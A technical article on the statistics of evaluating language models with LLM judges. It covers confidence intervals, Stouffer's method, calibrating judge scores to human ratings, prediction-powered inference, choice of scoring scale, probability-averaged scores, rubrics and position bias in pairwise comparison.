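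Readers should also check what an interval represents. The research group Epoch AI's benchmark charts show intervals of one standard error either side of the score, rather than the 1.96 standard errors used for a 95% interval.

### When do small differences add up?

Small differences between successive models can add up to strong evidence of improvement. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability index. On that index, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October 2025, and the next six record holders scored 153.1, 155.1, 156.2, 158.6, 161.7 and 162.5, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Each model's interval overlaps the previous model's. The last step, from GPT-5.5 Pro to Fable 5, is only 0.8 points, while each interval extends about 3 points either side. But the total rise of 12 points is far larger than the uncertainty. Luck can't explain a rise of that size, even though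 a list of record holders exaggerates the trend a little because it can only go up.

The same reasoning applies to two models tested on several benchmarks. Suppose a new model leads an old one by 0.9, 1.4, 0.6, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.7 standard errors on six benchmarks. No lead is significant on its own. Stouffer's method combines them by dividing their sum by the square root of their number, which gives 6.0/√6 = 2.45, above the 1.96 needed for significance (p = 0.014). The benchmarks can use different scales because each lead is measured in standard errors.

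The calculation has to include every benchmark the developer ran. If two equally good models take 12 benchmarks and the developer reports only the six that most favor the new model, the combined z-score will average about 1.8, which is close to significance.

The errors must also be independent, which they are not if one judge scores every benchmark. For five benchmarks as noisy as MT-Bench, with 80 items each, Anand's variances give a threshold for the average lead of about 0.24 points if a different judge with independent biases scores each benchmark. If one judge scores all five and is biased toward the same systems on each, the threshold is 0.49, barely below the 0.54 for a single benchmark. Consistent gains across benchmarks may then reflect only the judge's bias toward the new model's style.

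To estimate how large a lead is, the analyst can average the leads on a common scale and give more weight to the more precise ones. If d is the lead on one benchmark and SE its standard error, the pooled lead is

Σ(d/SE²) / Σ(1/SE²)

and its standard error is 1/√Σ(1/SE²). The table applies this to Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the two leaderboards, treating their Elo points as equivalent.

| Leaderboard | Lead of Sonnet 5.5 over Opus 5.5 | Standard error | 95% interval |
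|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | −28 | 17.7 | −63 to 7 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15 | 7.2 | 1 to 29 |
| Pooled | 9 | 6.7 | −4 to 22 |

Sonnet 5.5 looks more clearly ahead on AA-Briefcase alone than on the two leaderboards combined, where its lead isn't significant. But its margin over Opus 5.5 differs by 43 points between the leaderboards, with a standard error of about 19, which is more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.02). Sonnet 5.5 may be better at the long projects in AA-Briefcase, and Opus 5.5 at the standalone tasks in GDPval-AA. If so, the average lead of 9 points describes neither kind of work, and someone choosing between the models would learn more from the leaderboard whose tasks are closer to their own work.

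## Can human ratings repair a judge's scale?

Researchers can use a calibration set (outputs that both people and the judge have scored) to put the judge's scores on the human scale, to remove the judge's bias from a comparison of two systems, or to detect smaller differences between the systems. A method that achieves one of these goals may not achieve the others. For example, subtracting two points from all of a lenient judge's scores puts them on the human scale, but it changes neither the difference between two systems nor the power to detect it.

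### Mapping judge scores to human scores

The simplest methods replace each judge score with a score on the human scale. The table shows four of them applied to Judge C from the first section, which added four points to every human score but could not go above 10.

| Judge C's score | Human scores | Mean offset | Linear rescaling | Percentile matching | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
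| 6 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4, 4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 5, 5 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6, 6, 7, 8 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.75 |

The mean offset subtracts the average gap between judge and human scores, here 3.7 points. Linear rescaling also stretches the judge's scores to match the spread of the human scores. Percentile matching replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. Judge C's tens make up the top 40% of its scores, so their midpoint is the 80th percentile, where the human scores change from 6 to 7.

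Isotonic regression finds the curve that best fits the human scores without ever falling as the judge's score rises. In this example, it returns the average human score at each judge score, because those averages never fall. If people had given the second answer a 1 instead of a 3, the averages for judge scores of 6 and 7 would be 2 and 1, and the regression would replace both with their mean, 1.5.

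All four methods give the last four answers the same new score, although people scored them from 6 to 8. Any rule that uses only the judge's score has this limit, because it must give answers with equal scores the same new score. As explained earlier, linear rescaling doesn't change power. A curved mapping can change it somewhat by giving more weight to one part of the scale, but it can't separate answers that the judge scored the same.

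### What calibration did for essay scores

Rangel and Davalos tested another method, learned cut-points, on their 1,000 student essays. Cut-points mark where each human score level begins on the judge's output. The researchers first placed them so that each level held the same share of essays as in the human scores, then moved them one at a time to maximise agreement on the calibration set. Their measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa:

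κ = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

The sums run over all combinations of a human score i and a judge score j. O is the number of essays with that combination, E is the number expected if the judge's scores were shuffled at random, and the weight w is proportional to (i − j)². A two-point error therefore counts four times as much as a one-point error. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

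Kappa doesn't distinguish leniency from compression. In the first section's table, the lenient Judge A has a kappa of 0.60 and the compressed Judge B has 0.59. Subtracting two points from each of Judge A's scores raises its kappa to 1. Changing Judge B's 4s to 2s and its 6s to 8s raises its kappa to 0.91, although six of the ten answers are still tied at 5. Kappa can therefore rise a lot without the judge telling any more answers apart.

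The table shows kappa on essays outside the calibration set. For comparison, two human raters agree at 0.745.

| Scoring method | 25 calibration essays | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncalibrated | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.590 |
| Best model, cut-points | 0.496 | 0.538 | 0.601 |
| Average of three best models, cut-points | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Essay length alone | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
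| Three best models plus length | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.771 |

The uncalibrated row rises because the researchers also used the calibration essays to choose the best model. With up to 200 calibration essays, cut-points lowered a single model's agreement, and with 400 they raised it only to 0.601. The models gave almost only 2s, 3s and 4s, so a mapping could produce more 5s only by raising every 4 to a 5. With 100 calibration essays, the share of essays off by two or more points rose from 6.6% to 19.6%.

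Adding essay length worked much better because it supplied information that the scores lacked. In one fit, the combined score was −6.91 + 0.57 × (the three models' average) + 1.39 × (the natural logarithm of the word count). If all three models give two essays a 3, and one essay has 610 words and the other 300, their combined scores are about 3.7 and 2.7, which the cut-points turn into a 4 and a 3.

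Adding length to the formula is risky, though. Rangel and Davalos advise against using such a formula for consequential decisions, because it partly reproduces the human raters' habit of rewarding long essays. In a comparison of AI systems, it would favour the wordier one. The formula also doesn't transfer reliably. When they fitted it on six essay assignments and applied it to a seventh, kappa averaged 0.74, but on the assignment with the longest essays it was 0.63, compared with 0.70 for an uncalibrated model.

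Removing a judge's preference for length can also make the judge worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that this correction helped when human raters did not reward length. On SummEval, where human scores correlated with summary length at 0.79, it made the judge worse at picking the best summaries.

### Anchor essays and new versions of a judge

Sunkavalli tried simpler corrections on the Portuguese exam essays, using a few human-scored essays as anchors. Before correction, the judges' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. A mean offset reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays and 160 with 100. With 100 anchors, linear rescaling reduced it to 154, but percentile matching, which has more to estimate, reduced it only to 178. Most of the error remained because the judges disagreed with the human scores on particular essays, which an offset can't correct.

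The remaining errors matter when scores are used to pass or fail essays. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. The offset reduced this share to 10%, but it raised the share that failed on the human scores and passed on Nova Lite's from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

Anchors are more useful when the judge changes. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have produced the false 133-point decline described earlier. Anchoring each version separately to 100 human-scored essays reduced that decline to 0.1 points on average, but a single calibration could still be wrong by about 13 points either way.

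Detecting such a shift requires no human scores. The developer has both versions score the same essays and tests the paired differences. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five version changes in Sunkavalli's study. The fifth, from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, was a shift of only 19 points and took about 100 essays to detect. The standard deviation of the differences ranged from 47 to 104 points across the pairs of versions, so the minimum detectable effect (MDE) with 20 essays is roughly 30 to 65 points. Saving the old version's scores is wise because a provider may withdraw the model.

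Judges can also be aligned with one another without human ratings. On Meta's GIM benchmark, Patel and colleagues estimated each judge's leniency in logits and subtracted it. After this correction, a single judge's estimate for a configuration differed from the five-judge estimate by about 0.13 logits on average. That difference is still twice the average gap between neighbouring configurations, and the correction does not remove the ways in which the judges all differ from human opinion.

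### Correcting a pass rate

For pass/fail judges, Lee and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. It reverses the equation given earlier for the failure rate a judge reports. If r is the reported failure rate, the corrected rate is

f = (r − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. The lenient judge from the earlier example catches 60% of failures (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of good answers (its specificity). If it reports a failure rate of 7.8%, the corrected rate is (0.078 − 0.02)/0.58, or 10%.

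The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + f² × sens(1 − sens)/m_bad + (1 − f)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_good] / J²

where n is the number of items the judge scored, and m_bad and m_good are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. The table uses 1,000 items and a calibration set with 100 answers of each kind.

| Method | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
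| Uncorrected | 7.8% | 6.1% to 9.5% |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 10% | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| Corrected, error rates estimated | 10% | 4.6% to 15.4% |

The uncorrected interval is narrow but excludes the true rate of 10%. Dividing by J widens it by a factor of 1.7, and uncertainty about the judge's error rates then nearly doubles it. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because the judge will wrongly flag only about two of 100 good answers. Labelling 144 good answers and 56 bad ones would narrow the margin from 5.4 to 5.1 points.

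Lee and colleagues' full interval also adds a few imaginary observations to each count, which helps in small samples. They simulated a judge that passed 30% of wrong answers and failed 10% of right ones. With 1,000 items and 200 labels, the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On real Chatbot Arena votes, the corrected intervals also had good coverage, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

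With intervals this wide, it may be better to use human ratings of a sample of the outputs alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. By their condition, a judge that scores unlimited items and is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right about 85% of the time if half the answers are good, 93% if 90% are good, and 99% if 99% are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

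The same approach extends to rating scales. Lee and colleagues explain in a conference poster that a table of how often each true score receives each judge score replaces sensitivity and specificity. If the judge compresses the scale so much that answers of different quality get nearly the same mix of scores, reversing the table becomes unstable, just as dividing by a small J does.

### Why two systems need separate labels

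Measuring a judge's error rates on one system and reusing them for others can make comparisons less accurate. Suppose two systems both fail on 10% of items, and the judge wrongly fails 2% of good answers from each. It catches 60% of the first system's failures but only 40% of the second's, so it reports failure rates of 7.8% and 5.8%. If the developer corrects both with the first system's error rates, the results are 10% and 6.6%, which enlarges the false difference from 2 points to 3.4.

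Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem on real questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, shared calibration gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and a confidence interval for the difference in J between the two. Sharing labels requires that this interval include zero, but that isn't sufficient, because a small calibration set could easily miss a difference in J.

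Separate labels for each system remove this bias, but the estimates are still noisy when J is small. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered inference gave steadier estimates.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from human scores and uses the judge to adjust for luck in which items people rated. People rate a random sample of the outputs, the judge scores all of them, and the estimated mean is

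(human average on rated items) + λ × (judge's average on unrated items − judge's average on rated items)

In the basic version, λ is 1. If the rated items happen to have low judge scores, the second term is positive and raises the estimate. The judge's leniency cancels within the brackets. Even a very poor judge doesn't bias the result, because the two judge averages are equal in expectation when people rate a random sample.

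To compare two systems, people rate both systems' answers to the same items, and item-by-item differences replace the scores:

Δ = H_rated + λ × (D_unrated − D_rated)

H is the average difference between the systems in human scores, and D is the same difference in judge scores. If the judge favours one system by 0.2 points, both D terms include that 0.2, so it cancels too.

Suppose a judge scores two systems on 1,000 items and people also rate both on 100 of them. The second system leads by 0.25 points in the human scores. In the judge's scores, it leads by 0.04 on those 100 items and 0.10 on the other 900. With λ = 1, the estimated lead is 0.25 + (0.10 − 0.04), or 0.31.

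If the standard deviation of the differences is 1.7 for the human ratings and 0.7 for the judge's scores, and the two sets of differences correlate at 0.6, the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.59. The human ratings alone would give −0.08 to 0.58. Adding the judge's scores narrows the interval and makes the lead significant, but the interval is still far wider than 1,000 human-rated items would give.

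A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the best value as

λ = Cov(H, D) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(D))

where n is the number of rated items and N the number of unrated ones, and the covariance and variance are those of the item-by-item differences. The best λ is near zero for a useless judge and can exceed 1 for a judge that compresses the scale. In the example it is about 1.3, so the method compensates for compression without a separate rescaling step.

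According to Lee and colleagues, their correction from sensitivity and specificity still works if the calibration set and the test set have different shares of good answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI can be biased when the shares differ, so people should rate a random sample of the outputs being tested. With such a sample, PPI is often more precise than the correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which PPI-style estimates have strictly smaller variance.

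### Why high agreement can be misleading

Researchers often validate a judge against a sample of human ratings, report high agreement, and then run ordinary tests on the judge's raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, high agreement did not prevent false positives. For most measures of agreement on rating scales, including quadratic weighted kappa, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. The rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement did reduce false positives, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce them 37% of the time.

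This is probably because a judge's bias is easier to detect when its random error is small. Suppose two systems are equally good on average, but a judge gives one an extra 0.2 points. There are 200 items, human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the real differences between the systems on each item have a standard deviation of 1. If the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, its correlation with human scores is about 0.71 and the test finds a false difference 23% of the time. With the same bias but a random error of only 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.95 and the false positive rate to 64%.

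Pass rates have a related problem. Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge that agrees with people on 99% of answers could misorder two systems whose pass rates differ by almost two percentage points, because its errors could raise one pass rate and lower the other.

Arawjo shows the effect on 860 real essays by students learning English. The average scores of six LLM judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human ratings, which researchers usually call "substantial agreement". The raw judge scores differed significantly between four essay topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic's essays by 0.15 points. After correction using PPI and 30 human-rated essays per topic, the false difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When the human-rated essays were chosen at random 300 times, the corrected scores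 differed significantly between topics in only 3.7% of cases.

PPI therefore makes the comparison trustworthy whether or not agreement is high. Agreement still determines how much the judge adds to the human ratings. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, n rated items out of a total of N are worth about

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

rated items without a judge. From simulations, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about 1.5. Below 0.2, the gain is too small to justify the trouble. Even at 0.4, 30 human labels and 300 judge scores are worth only about 47 human labels. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels per system, and not using them to adjust the judge's prompt.

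In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the humans' score differences on each item, which is usually lower than the correlation between their scores. Suppose the human scores have a variance of 3, including 2 from item difficulty that both systems share, and the judge adds independent errors with a variance of 1. For single scores, ρ² is 3/4. Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes the shared difficulty but not the judge's errors, so ρ² for the differences is 1/2. A judge validated on individual scores may therefore help less than expected in a paired comparison.

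### Is there a limit of twice the data?

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no better than the system it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Their theorem covers pass/fail scores when the items for human labeling are chosen at random. It assumes that the judge agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the system passes. For a system that passes 90% of items, the limit applies to any judge with 50% to 90% accuracy.

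The proof has two steps. First, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can have a smaller variance than PPI with the best λ, so the gain is at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). Second, under the assumption about accuracy, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the factor is at most 2.

An example shows why ρ² stays low. Suppose a system fails on 10 of 100 items and the judge makes 10 errors. At best, the judge catches all 10 failures and wrongly fails 10 good answers, so only half of its reported failures are real. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead misses five failures and wrongly fails five good answers, ρ² is 0.20 and each label is worth 1.25.

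In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below 2 for pass/fail judging, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain, but it was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the system it evaluates, so it still applies to better judges if the systems improve as fast.

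The gain can exceed the limit of 2 if judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many errors as the system, the maximum gain is 4. A judge that has the correct answer to a hard question, as in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, can easily be more accurate than the system answering it. Arawjo's simulations show a gain of about 2.3 when ρ² is 0.6. This is consistent with the theorem because the simulated judge doesn't meet the theorem's assumption about accuracy.

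Having people rate more of the outputs on which the judge is unreliable helps less. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated that this reduces the number of human labels needed by at most 12.9%, even when ρ² is 0.8 for one kind of output and 0.1 for the other.

Another approach is to give the estimator more information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that takes reliable limits on those rates from outside the labelled sample. But the result then depends on those limits being right for the system under test, and error rates can differ greatly between two models, as Fiedler's biology example shows.

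### How many human labels does more power take?

Kim's formula gives the number of human labels needed to match a larger study without a judge. If such a study would need n* rated items, and the judge scores N items in total, people have to rate

n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

People rate two systems' answers to each item on a scale from 1 to 10. Suppose the true difference between the systems is 0.34 points and the item-by-item differences in human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7. Without a judge, 80% power requires about 196 human-rated items. The table shows the power with 100 human-rated items and 2,000 judge-scored items, then the number of human-rated items needed for 80% power.

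| ρ² for the differences | Power, 100 rated items | Rated items for 80% power, 400 judge-scored | Rated items for 80% power, 2,000 judge-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no useful judge) | 52% | 196 | 196 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 174 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 72% | 147 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 130 | 104 |
| 0.7 | 93% | 90 | 64 |

With a judge at Arawjo's threshold of 0.4, raising the power from 72% to 80% takes 23 more rated items. At a ρ² of 0.4, people would still have to rate 118 items even with unlimited judge scores. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more human labels, provided the number of judge scores grows in the same proportion.

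The main uncertainty in such a plan is ρ², which has to be estimated from a pilot or an earlier study. If 30 rated items give a ρ² of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.65, so the judge could be nearly useless or very helpful. A developer who plans for 0.4 when the true value is 0.2 would collect 123 labels instead of the 160 needed for 80% power, and would have about 69% power.

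## Which ways of asking the judge separate models better?

Human labels and extra judges make an evaluation more expensive. Changing the judge's instructions, the form of its verdict or the items is often cheaper, and Anand found that these changes can matter more than the number of judges.

Changing the scale or prompt makes two systems easier to tell apart if it raises the ratio of their average score difference to the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. With one judge, the number of items needed for 80% power is about 7.84 divided by the square of this ratio. Suppose one system leads another by 0.12 points on a 1-to-5 scale, where the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, and by 0.30 points on a 1-to-10 scale, where they have a standard deviation of 1.7. The ratios are 0.15 and 0.18, so the test needs about 350 items on the shorter scale and 250 on the longer one.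 However, most researchers who compared scales and prompts instead measured how closely the judge's scores match human scores.

### How wide should the scale be?

A wider scale lets the judge record smaller differences, but this helps only if the judge uses the extra steps. A judge that gives nearly every answer 8 out of 10 may give nearly every answer 85 out of 100. Changing the range can also add or remove a number that the judge overuses.

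Sato and colleagues asked their four small judges to score the same texts from 1 to 5, from 0 to 9 and from 1 to 100. The table shows how well the judges' scores for grammar corrections correlated with human scores.

| Judge | 1–5 | 0–9 | 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The 1-to-5 range did well for grammar corrections, but not for English-to-German translations, where Gemma did best with a range of 1 to 100, and Llama 3 and Qwen2 did best with 0 to 9. With about 3,400 grammar corrections, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.015, so Mistral's drop to 0.25 is probably real, but the differences among Gemma's three values may be noise.

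Spreading the scores out did not reliably make them more accurate. Sato and colleagues also reweighted each judge's scores so that their distribution resembled that of human scores. For the translations, this cut the kurtosis of Mistral's scores (used to measure bunching) from 53 to 3.4, but their correlation with human scores fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Raising the temperature also reduced bunching, but correlations were highest at the models' default settings.

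In a larger comparison, LLM and human scores agreed most on the shortest scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six LLMs scored the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls if one group is consistently more generous. Some of the dip on the 0–10 scale may come from the human raters, because the six men among them also agreed less with one another on that scale (0.84) than on the 0–5 scale (0.90).

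MT-Bench was an exception, with the best agreement on the 0-to-10 scale (0.57). But only 25 of the 150 items came from MT-Bench, so the 95% interval for that figure runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested small judges on five scoring ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and found none that was best in general. Each range gave the highest correlation with human scores in at least one of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Switching from 1–5 to 1–10 raised Gemma 2 9B's correlation from 0.14 to 0.18 for translations, but lowered it from 0.41 to 0.38 for the helpfulness of chatbot answers.

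They also chose the scoring method for each combination on one part of the data and tested it on another. This gave an average correlation of 0.187, compared with 0.181 for always using 1 to 10 and 0.149 for always using 1 to 5. Tuning the range therefore gained almost nothing over a fixed scale from 1 to 10.

The results conflict partly because the experiments tested different things. The students and judges in the *Grading Scale Impact* study could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 out of 5, so changing the scale changed its endpoints but not the number of steps. In the other two experiments, a wider range also had more steps, and the analyses used ordinary correlations, which don't measure leniency. The tasks and judges also differed.

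None of the three experiments measured how well a scale separates systems, and agreement with people is a poor substitute. Leniency lowers a judge's agreement with people but not its power, while a coarse scale can raise agreement and lower power. Suppose people and a judge would both give two systems averages of 6.8 and 7.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. On a scale from 1 to 3, they might all give nearly every answer a 2. The judge would match the people on nearly every answer, but neither would detect the difference between the systems.

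A developer can test scales by having the judge score the same pilot answers on each one and calculating the ratio above for several pairs of systems. These pairs shouldn't include the systems in the final comparison, because trying five scales and keeping the one that gives a new model the largest lead would produce false positives.

### Using all of the judge's probabilities

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Most evaluations keep only the most likely score or draw one at random. Some instead calculate the average score, Σ s × p(s), where p(s) is the probability of score s. In this invented example, the judge's most likely score is the same for two answers, but the averages differ.

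| Score | Probability, answer A | Probability, answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | 30% |
| 8 | 70% | 60% |
| 9 | 20% | 10% |
| Likeliest score | 8 | 8 |
| Average score | 8.1 | 7.8 |

If the judge drew one score at random for each answer, the two would tie 47% of the time and B would score higher 14% of the time. The average removes this noise without any extra calls. For the evaluation on a scale from 1 to 10 described earlier, removing random noise of 0.6 points from each score would lower the minimum detectable effect with 200 items from 0.34 to 0.29. Averaging five repeated scores would lower it to 0.30 but take five times as many calls.

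Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the average of a judge's score distribution is more accurate than its likeliest score. GPT-4o and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters judged pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

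Nearly all of the gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and its average scores were higher for the better answer in 72% of those. A tie counts as half right, which is also what breaking it at random would score on average, so using the averages adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points.

A finer scale did not remove the need for the score probabilities. When GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied even more often, on 20% of pairs. Ties between its rounded averages fell from 16% to 3%, but its unrounded averages were slightly less accurate.

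Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring made its score probabilities less informative. For GPT-4o, the typical standard deviation of the score distribution fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3, because a judge that has just written an argument for an 8 will almost certainly give an 8. When Wang and colleagues had judges score answers and used the average of each score distribution, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 87.4% to 88.0% for GPT-4o.

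This is weak evidence against reasoning in current judges, because the experiment used models from 2024 and one short explanation per score. A model trained to reason at length may find errors that it would miss if it scored the answer immediately. But its final probabilities reflect only one line of reasoning, so the developer should average the scores from several separate runs instead. That also works when a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities.

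In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) combined averaging with a 100-point scale. They measured how often a judge's scores for two answers conflicted with its own choice between them. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the conflict rate was 23.3% with ordinary scores out of 5 and 14.9% with the combined method. Averaging alone lowered it to 17.1%, and the 100-point scale alone to 17.9%.

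Some of this improvement is automatic. A tied score counts as a conflict whenever the judge picks a winner in the direct comparison, so even breaking ties at random would lower the conflict rate. The gain in accuracy was smaller. On the 100-point scale, the new scores were closer to the reference than the ordinary scores were in about 55% of cases for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

Any bias a judge has toward particular numbers also affects the averages. If a judge assigns extra probability to 10 whatever the answer, every average will be higher, and the differences between them may be smaller.

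### Rubrics and reference answers

A good rubric specifies which differences matter, and a reference answer gives the judge something to check a response against. Anand measured their combined effect on MT-Bench by scoring the same kind of answers in two ways. The first used a generic rubric with one overall score from 0 to 5. The second used MT-Bench's own prompt and 1-to-10 scale, with GPT-4 reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. The table compares the two methods on the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges.

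| Measure | Generic rubric | MT-Bench's own method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score variance due to systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Reliability, one judge and 30 items | 0.483 | 0.685 |
| Single-judge limit | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| Judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items | 18 | 3 |
| Significance threshold, converted to a 0–5 scale | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The threshold in points barely fell, so most of the gain came from larger differences between systems. The figures imply that the standard deviation of the systems' averages rose from about 0.21 to 0.30 points. Measured in those standard deviations, the threshold fell from 2.9 to 1.9.

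With MT-Bench's own method, the reliability of one judge is still limited to just below 0.8. Reaching 0.75 takes only 77 items with one judge, or 30 with two.

The experiment changed the prompt, the scale and the references together, so it can't show which of them helped. Anand describes the change as free per call, but with the longer prompts one judge returned empty replies so often that Anand had to drop it. The higher limit means only that the judges agreed more about the systems. If GPT-4's reference answer to a mathematics question is wrong, every judge that relies on it may make the same mistake, which would increase their agreement.

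Changes to a prompt can alter scores even when the criteria stay the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested several such changes on five judges in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Listing the rubric from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3-8B's on one benchmark. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores. Some of these changes slightly improved agreement with human scores and others reduced it, depending on the judge.

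Adding a reference answer marked 5 out of 5 had a larger effect. It changed 35% to 49% of scores on two benchmarks and gave the highest or nearly the highest correlation with human scores. With references marked 1 to 4, three of the five judges tended to give answers a mark similar to the reference's. A developer who includes a reference should therefore use an excellent answer and rescore the older systems with it, since scores with and without the reference aren't comparable.

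More detailed criteria don't always help. In a small trial by Anand, a checklist separated systems about four times worse than a single overall score. Reference answers suit mathematics problems, which usually have one right answer, better than poetry, where a judge may mark down a good poem for differing from the reference.

### Choosing between two answers

In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each on a scale. Two judges can therefore agree on which answer is better even if one would score more leniently or use more of the scale.

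Anand's pairwise experiment, which used GPT-4o mini as the common opponent, shows how much this can help. For the 11 systems with complete data, the single-judge limit was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1), and one judge with 24 items reached a reliability of 0.93. High reliability was easier to achieve because the systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, but the limit was still at least 0.954 without the models from 2023. The interval for that figure starts at 0.824, which is above the limit for either way of scoring MT-Bench.

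The advantage of comparing answers over scoring them separately may depend on the judge's ability. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared two answers (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%), but Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate when comparing (74.2%) than when scoring separately (79.3%). They suggest that a judge needs to be more capable to benefit from seeing both answers. They also found that Llama did better when it had only two verdicts to choose from than when it could also choose a tie or degrees of preference.

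### Balancing the order

Judges often favour whichever answer comes first. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. This advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and for one system it was 25 points.

Always showing the tested system first doesn't solve the problem. Compared with a balanced test, it raises each system's win rate by half the advantage that system gets from being shown first rather than second, so the error cancels only if two systems have the same advantage. Because this advantage varies across systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, the error in the difference between two systems would typically be about 5 points. Some of the variation is probably noise from the small number of items, so the real error may be smaller.

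The usual solution is to show every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and 40% when A comes second. If the developer keeps only the verdicts, A wins once and B wins once, so the result is a tie. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives A 65%, because the judge preferred A more strongly in the first order than it preferred B in the second.

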